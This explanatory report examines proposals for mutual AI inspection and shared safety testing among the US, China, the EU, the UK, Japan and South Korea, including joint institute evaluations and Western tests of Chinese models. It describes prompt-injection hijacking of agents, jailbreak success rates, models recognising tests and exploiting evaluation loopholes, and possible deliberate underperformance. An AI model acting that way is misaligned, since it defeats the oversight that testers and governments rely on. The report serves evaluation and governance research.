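# Mutual inspection and shared safety testing of frontier AI among the United States, China, the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea

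## What would be inspected, and by whom

Mutual inspection of frontier AI is a proposal for states that build or regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models to admit each other's inspectors, or those of a body they all accept, to check that each keeps its safety promises. Under shared safety testing, a more modest idea, the states agree on common tests and accept each other's results. Both are forms of verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as the processes and tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules. The United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea have the developers, regulators or testers that such an arrangement would need.

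As of December 2026, there is no public sign of mutual inspection of AI between any two of the six. The United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, but the passages of the two governments' texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for talks and messages and do not mention inspectors. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* lists model testing among the subjects of the dialogue, but that does not give either side a right of access. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how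 it will work.

### From chips to a released model

Frontier models need specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips together in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing capacity. They measure the work done in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. This total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run.

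A foreign inspector who knows how many chips a state has, and where they are, can set an upper limit on what it could have trained in a given time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a round figure for a heavily used H100, ten thousand chips would need about 58 days for a run of that size and about 290 days for one of 10^26 FLOP.

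The main training run, which developers call pre-training, takes weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. An inspector would want to know whether a run above some agreed size took place and whether the state declared it. Counting chips will not settle this, because the chips that train a model can also answer users' requests, and the two uses look much alike to someone walking through a data centre. The inspector would also need to find out about workloads, the jobs that the chips do.

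In post-training, which follows, the developer refines the model on smaller datasets or rewards it for good answers. This stage takes less compute, but Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from it and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. They mention a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that was fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs, reportedly for about $10,000. An agreement that counted only pre-training operations would miss such fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart base much of their analysis on pre-training but accept that states may later have to look at post-training and everyday use as well.

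The developer ends up with a file of numbers, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A foreign government may want to know how well the developer protects that file from theft, but the developer has good reason to keep foreign governments away from it. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no company had reached even the third level of a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, the level likely to stop criminal groups and disloyal staff.

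Before releasing a model, developers run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Inspectors could check both the test results and what the developer did about them. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year on how they would manage such risks, as Bengio and colleagues report, but most such commitments remain voluntary. A foreign state might ask for proof that a company followed its own document when a test came out badly.

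A developer can also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Unreleased models and unpublished research are the hardest items to inspect, because outsiders have no product to test and may not know what to ask for. The evidence is in internal records and in what staff know. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well and to cover a wide range of claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think evidence from personnel is too unreliable, and too risky for security, for an agreement to rely on it alone. Their caution seems right where the employer and the government are on the same side, since a whistleblower then has nobody in their own country to turn to.

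A model is easier to inspect after release because outsiders can test it. This is true of both open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the released version is the one that passed the tests, or whether the company uses a version with fewer safeguards internally.

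All of this assumes that the inspectors know where to go. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats detecting undeclared sites, or "dark compute", as a critical challenge for any agreement that restricts frontier AI, and examines the seabed as a possible hiding place. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI that located the facilities for only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so a state with satellites and spies would do better. But the gap is wide, and inspecting the declared sites would not show what is happening at the others.

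### A shared standard and an inspection

Under a shared standard, two states apply the same test to their models and interpret the results in the same way. Inspection verifies that the developer ran the test and kept its promise. People often discuss the two together and can easily mistake progress on one for progress on the other.

Suppose that the United States and China agreed on a test of whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, with the same questions, marking and maximum score for release. China then reports that a new model scored below the limit. American officials would understand the score, but they would not know whether the model tested is the one in use, whether the developer had trained it to do badly, or whether a stronger model was running in another building. Chinese officials would have the same problem with an American score. The score could also mislead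 without anyone cheating. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so an honest developer may report a falsely reassuring result.

Inspectors need a standard to judge their findings against. With access to every log in a data centre, they might establish that its chips performed 5 × 10^25 operations of training last spring, but they could not tell whether that was a violation unless the parties had written a rule to define one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data traffic between an AI cluster and the outside world. The method yields raw evidence of compute use, but the paper explicitly leaves others to decide which workloads to allow. Scher and Thiergart face the same problem, and use the size of a training run as a stand-in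 for danger because it is unclear how to sort future AI development into the dangerous and the safe.

According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board includes proper safety testing by developers among the things to verify. An inspector cannot judge whether a developer has tested properly until the parties agree on what a proper test is.

Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep parts of their own tests secret, because a developer or a rival state that knows the questions can prepare a model for them. If so, a common test becomes easier to game as states share more of it. States could share the method and the marking but withhold the questions. Each would then have to trust that the others' hidden questions measure what they are claimed to measure and do not, for instance, probe a foreign model for commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues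 want researchers to develop "meta-evaluations" to show that a private test does what its owner says, though they acknowledge that these may never be perfect.

### When the possible violator is a government

Most thinking about AI rules concerns a government and the companies on its territory. Belfield sets out what a regulator can ask of these companies: advance notice of large training runs, details of how model weights are secured, reports on large data centres, and the results of safety tests. Over time, he would tighten these duties into requirements for approval before training, audits of data centres, and permission to release. Such a regulator can send auditors without the company's consent, and Belfield suggests that it could deny chips to a company that refuses oversight.

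Nobody has that power over states, and the opponent is different. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that spends billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. They want verification and enforcement together to make a violation orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long as normal, although they accept weaker measures that add up. They also warn against inferring what a state could do from what companies do today. Companies gather their chips in a few very large data centres when that is cheaper. A government with something to hide might accept the extra cost and spread the work over many small ones, and Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that it would lose little efficiency by doing so.

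Inspection methods also differ in how much consent they need, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts them on that basis. Some, which arms controllers call national technical means, require little or no access to the suspected state. Others work only if that state lets inspectors in, and a last group depends on rules about the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues similarly distinguish unilateral checks, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which a "Prover" tries to demonstrate compliance and a "Verifier" weighs the evidence. In a mutual arrangement, each state plays both roles. Unilateral checks can reveal a rival's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but they can't reliably show what computations it is running. The Verifier needs the Prover's help to learn that, and the more the Prover shows,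 the more it fears for its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political problem for some of the agreements they study.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would sit between the two levels, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would align the domestic regimes and monitor them. This would spare it much of the daily work of supervising companies, but it would not solve the problem of a state that itself breaks the rules, because the domestic regulator whose records the agency checks belongs to the government under suspicion. The later phases of Belfield's proposal therefore include trial inspections of data centres.

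Inspectors can already enter a data centre and count its chips if the host lets them. Proving to a suspicious government what those chips have computed, without revealing the computation, needs equipment and a mutually trusted data centre that states have yet to build. Published assessments rate these two tasks differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Harack and colleagues, in July 2025, rated rules on data-centre computation as not verifiable if states adopted them at once, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about what can be verified in the meantime, and argue that generous physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is probably true, but rivals are especially unlikely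 to grant that much access.

### What each of the six brings

The United States and China matter most because they build most of the frontier models. Of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues give as examples, eight come from American or Chinese developers, one from South Korea and one from the EU. The list is only illustrative, but it includes no system from a British or Japanese company. The EU's influence comes from its law, which gives it binding powers over models on its market wherever the developer is based.

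The UK, Japan and South Korea have government institutes that test AI. Belfield's September 2024 list of members of an international network of such bodies includes all three, along with the United States and the EU's AI Office; China had at that point only committed to founding an institute. The British institute is by far the best documented. A commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, gives the UK AI Security Institute a budget of nearly $90 million, against $15 million a year for its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's centre for innovation and standards in super intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which credits American developers with 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers with one. The UK therefore funds testers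 whose main subjects are abroad and who depend on foreign companies for access. They sometimes get it. The newsletter writer tomsmilton says in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, for safety testing.

The United States and China, the two states that others would most want to inspect, are poorly prepared to host inspectors. VOA reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Delo points out that no federal law requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government has far more power over its companies, but it has no central body for AI safety. Several agencies divide the supervision, and many of the best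 technical experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. In either country, a foreign inspector might well ask for information that the host government does not have.

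## Joint tests by allied government institutes, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, a network of government AI institutes has tested the same models together three times and published its findings. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is the only one of the six parties this report considers for mutual inspection that is not a member.

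The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with the US institute as its first chair, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

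In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute, CAISI, says it takes part in the network because it wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese institute could hardly join on those terms, and Western institutes that test Chinese models do so without China's cooperation.

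### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so they didn't need the developer's consent or see its secrets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school-level math word problems. SQuAD2.0 is a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, to catch models that make one up. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and only the American institute ran it. The members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to distinguish good models, but they wanted to study the testing procedure.

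On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Two of them used the same eight examples, yet Singapore got 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's reply and how long the reply could be. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK.

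The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined the wording. On a 100-point scale that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. If a treaty had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test, even though no institute had made a mistake. For a dangerous capability, the highest score is probably the most informative, because a malicious user would also refine the prompt. But a government that wants its own country's model to pass has a strong incentive to give only basic instructions.

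In the language test, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had supplied its examples of reasoning in English for every language. After a discussion, the members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages, February 2025

Native speakers had a large part in the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the full set of 699 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a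 model into ignoring its safeguards). The members translated or checked the prompts, and Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests on its own systems, and Japan did the same with the Japanese tests.

A third language model judged whether each response was acceptable. Human annotators then judged the same responses, and their verdicts took precedence. On average across the languages, they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's; the published results do not identify which model had which rate. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model scored only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

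The judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. This usually happened when a response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one test, the model was asked whether a lock of hair from a named man at a given address could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge rated this response acceptable because of the warning, but the human annotator rated it unacceptable.

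The UK led a separate strand on cybersecurity, summarised in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). British testers ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a benchmark that France had developed internally. They ran each item ten times, for a total of 800 runs of Cybench in English and Korean and 130,000 of the French test. Drawing on lessons from the pilot, the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results. The summary gives no success rates for the cyber tests and includes a warning not to treat either strand as evidence that a system is unsafe or ready for release.

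### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as e-mail, a web browser or a command line. The United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and the leakage of sensitive information, and the UK led another on cybersecurity.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud. The tools only simulated actions such as transferring money. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden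 instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent requests with a trap in them, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

Singapore ran two models as agents. Model A, a larger closed model, passed an average of about 46% of the tasks across the languages, ranging from 33% to 57%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Seah and colleagues cautiously interpret the drop from February's conversational tests as a sign that agents are harder to make safe. They may well be right, but the pass rate is a poor measure of safety because a low score could mean that an agent was either dangerous or incompetent. An agent also failed an innocent task if it refused to help or could not work the tools, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in failed execution.

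In tests with innocent users, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even when someone had planted a malicious instruction. The Canadian annotators suspected that the agents were just worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and predicted that the agents would become less safe as their Farsi improved. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely hard to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each type of task.

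Two further models served as judges. Model C, a large closed model, disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model D, a smaller open-weight model, on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed as innocent a request to transfer money from stolen accounts. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans. An automated judge might therefore score the same model too leniently in English and too harshly in Mandarin, which would complicate comparisons between American and Chinese results. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because annotators disagreed on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without first removing the name.

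In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly released models, E and F, on Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built, although CAISI did not take part. They began with common settings and ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time.

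The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average Intercode score by about 39%, but Model F's results hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already excluded unlikely words. (The list of findings at the end of the exercise's report swaps the two models.) Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes.

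Extra instructions to reason step by step did not help significantly, and neither model's performance fell much when the testers removed one of its tools. The agents worked around the missing tool, for instance by running command-line instructions from inside a Python program. Without the Python tool, however, Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode and Model E 13 times as many, so a laboratory with a tighter token limit might have recorded a larger drop.

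Faults in the test itself also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this error caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A laboratory that corrected the name would have reported a higher score for the same model.

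### Why a score may not carry over

Two laboratories that agree on prompts, tools and marking can still get different results by chance. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks in one laboratory and 40 of 100 in the other. If both were measuring the same underlying pass rate, the best estimate of it would be 70 out of 200, or 35%. The standard error of the difference would then be the square root of 0.35 × 0.65 × (1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.067. The observed difference of 0.10 is about 1.5 standard errors, below the 1.96 conventionally required for significance, so these results are not good evidence that the laboratories measured different things. With the same pass rates, each laboratory would need about 175 tasks to reach that threshold.

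By the same calculation, with 156 tasks in each language and a pass rate of about 35%, the pass rates in two languages would have to differ by nearly 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This calculation treats the two sets of tasks as independent, and comparing the translations task by task could reveal smaller differences. Most of the language results in the third exercise also come from a single run. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact percentages.

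Repeating the tasks reduces uncertainty, but the laboratories must then agree on how to count successes. In the cyber strand, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. A task solved in three of ten attempts counts as 0.3 of a success in an average over attempts, but as a full success in a count of tasks solved at least once. A government worried about hackers would prefer the count, because hackers can keep trying, while a developer might prefer to publish the average. Uncertainty in the cyber strand stopped falling after about five attempts.

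Translation can change what a question tests. In February 2025, Canada's annotators assessed the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so complying would not have infringed it. In agent tests, translators must also decide which parts of the code to translate. If they change a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to safety.

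A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the English tasks of the July exercise, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, did so and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Recognition seems to have made the agent look less safe, since it might have refused a request it thought was real. Inspectors worry more about a model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test. Two laboratories may also get different results because one has built more convincing tools. The simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not support the site's ordinary search commands, and a capable agent could notice that. Seven cases are too few to show how much recognition changed the scores, and the testers did not count such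 cases in the other languages.

### Who ran the models

A government that relies on another's test also has to trust whoever ran the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies each member's role in each of the three exercises. This gives 29 records instead of 30 because the United States missed the third exercise. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Singapore and the UK did so all three times.

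| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Led; ran models | Gave input on cyber analysis | Took no part |
| United Kingdom | Led; ran models | Led cyber strand; ran models | Led cyber strand; ran models |
| Japan | Role not on record | Co-led language strand; ran models in Japanese | Translated and annotated |
| South Korea | Role not on record | Translated and annotated | Ran its own variations |
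| EU AI Office | Role not on record | Gave input on cyber analysis | Ran models in cyber strand |

Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of the exercises. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the design, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues call this a gap in control and argue that each participant should lead at least one part of a test and have direct access to the models. Canada's position suggests that national wealth does not fully explain the gap. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published reports may omit some work and do not show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it.

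Allies can divide the work efficiently because an annotator in Ottawa can accept that transcripts from Singapore come from the stated model under the stated settings. American and Chinese officials would not trust each other's transcripts in this way, and each side would want to run the tests itself or watch the other do it. The closest precedent in the joint exercises is the repeat testing by Australia and Japan in February 2025, which was possible because the models were open-weight and every institute could have its own copy.

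### Tests before release, and guidance since

The United States and the UK went further together in late 2024, when their institutes jointly tested two closed models before release, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers had to agree to these tests because nobody else could provide the models. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Anthropic test and the Network's pilot as the first real signs of collaboration between the institutes. But he asked whether it would last, since the UK seemed to be moving away from forcing developers to submit models for testing and the American institute's future was in doubt.

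The American institute continued, but its emphasis changed in June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. It hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego that December, but by then it had gone from leading the joint exercises to taking no part in them.

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by October 2026. The members have instead turned to written guidance. In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on, the first of which, UK AISI reports, was the need for clear objectives. They published a fuller guide in July, when they met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to use the same scoring criteria and graders when they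 compare models. It allows more flexibility in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. The institutes had this problem with SQuAD2.0. According to the guide, testers should also record each change to a prompt and its effect on the result.

The guide is for independent evaluators who use existing automated tests. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or the interpretation of results. There is therefore still no common method for much of what a foreign government would most want to know. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members promise to turn to agents next. Even if they succeed, the guidance is voluntary and, unlike a formal recognition agreement, does not require any member to accept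 another's result in place of its own test.

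## Testing a rival's models without its cooperation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began evaluating Chinese models on its own in 2025, the year it dropped out of the allied exercises. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. CAISI didn't need Beijing's agreement, because leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

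### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI first tested three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the most capable of the three, on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber, where it solved over 20% more tasks. GPT-5-mini, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as the model in the cost comparison, did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek on average.

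The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, which the Network had also tested in July, an attacker plants hidden instructions for an agent to follow. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed these instructions 12 times as often as those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

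CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions and found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Such a test can detect bias towards only one government. When CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester working only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

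### Measuring the gap in months

In 2026, CAISI began to express its main result as a lag: how long ago the best American models were as capable as the Chinese model is now. It calculates the lag using item response theory, which school examiners use to separate pupils' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

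CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time. Its overall performance was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, but its relative performance varied by subject. It scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%, and 46% on a test of abstract reasoning, where Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

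DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests, but they do not seem to disagree about the results of a given test, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI's suite included two benchmarks that were not public. On one of them, PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The two models were only five points apart on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems.

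By July, the gap appeared narrower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had released in June. CAISI judged it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. Attacks that an automated system refined step by step took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though not as long as against the closed American ones.

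GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how a tester framed the request. It refused most of 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that had no such framing and involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. The biology benchmark does not check whether the answers are correct, so it measures willingness to help, not how useful the help would be.

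UK AISI tested the same model, among others, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a model released five months before it. The institute then had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

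UK AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates how far DeepSeek trails, because on the simulated network V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not itself at the frontier of cyber capability. UK AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and a model may stall on one because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The networks also have no defenders. However, the testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

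The newest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI evaluations is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had warned that the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Barry's data note for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index and found a longer lag.

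| Model | Tester | What the test covered | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several domains combined | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
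| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry (Epoch AI) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and published its study on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Within three months of the launch, the American and Japanese governments had each tested a leading Chinese model without needing Z.ai's permission.

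### What Chinese testers look for

Chinese researchers test American and Chinese models side by side. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. The paper covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The laboratory set a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red line, beyond which the developer should suspend development or deployment.

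No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line in cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. An update in February 2026 focused on five areas and left out the biological and chemical tests.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that helped the laboratory write the underlying framework, opened a public monitoring platform in November 2025. The platform began with about 50 models from Chinese, American and European developers, and covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It produces a risk index for each area by combining a score for what a model can do with a score for how safely it behaves.

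American and Chinese testers both worry about hacking and biological weapons. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models also cover hijacking, price and political content, while the Chinese testers also cover deception, self-replication and other ways in which people might lose control of a system. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the renamed American institute is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones, and to look for back doors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. A common test of cyber capability therefore looks feasible, but a common test for loss of control would require the Americans to take up a subject they have given little attention in their published evaluations of Chinese models.

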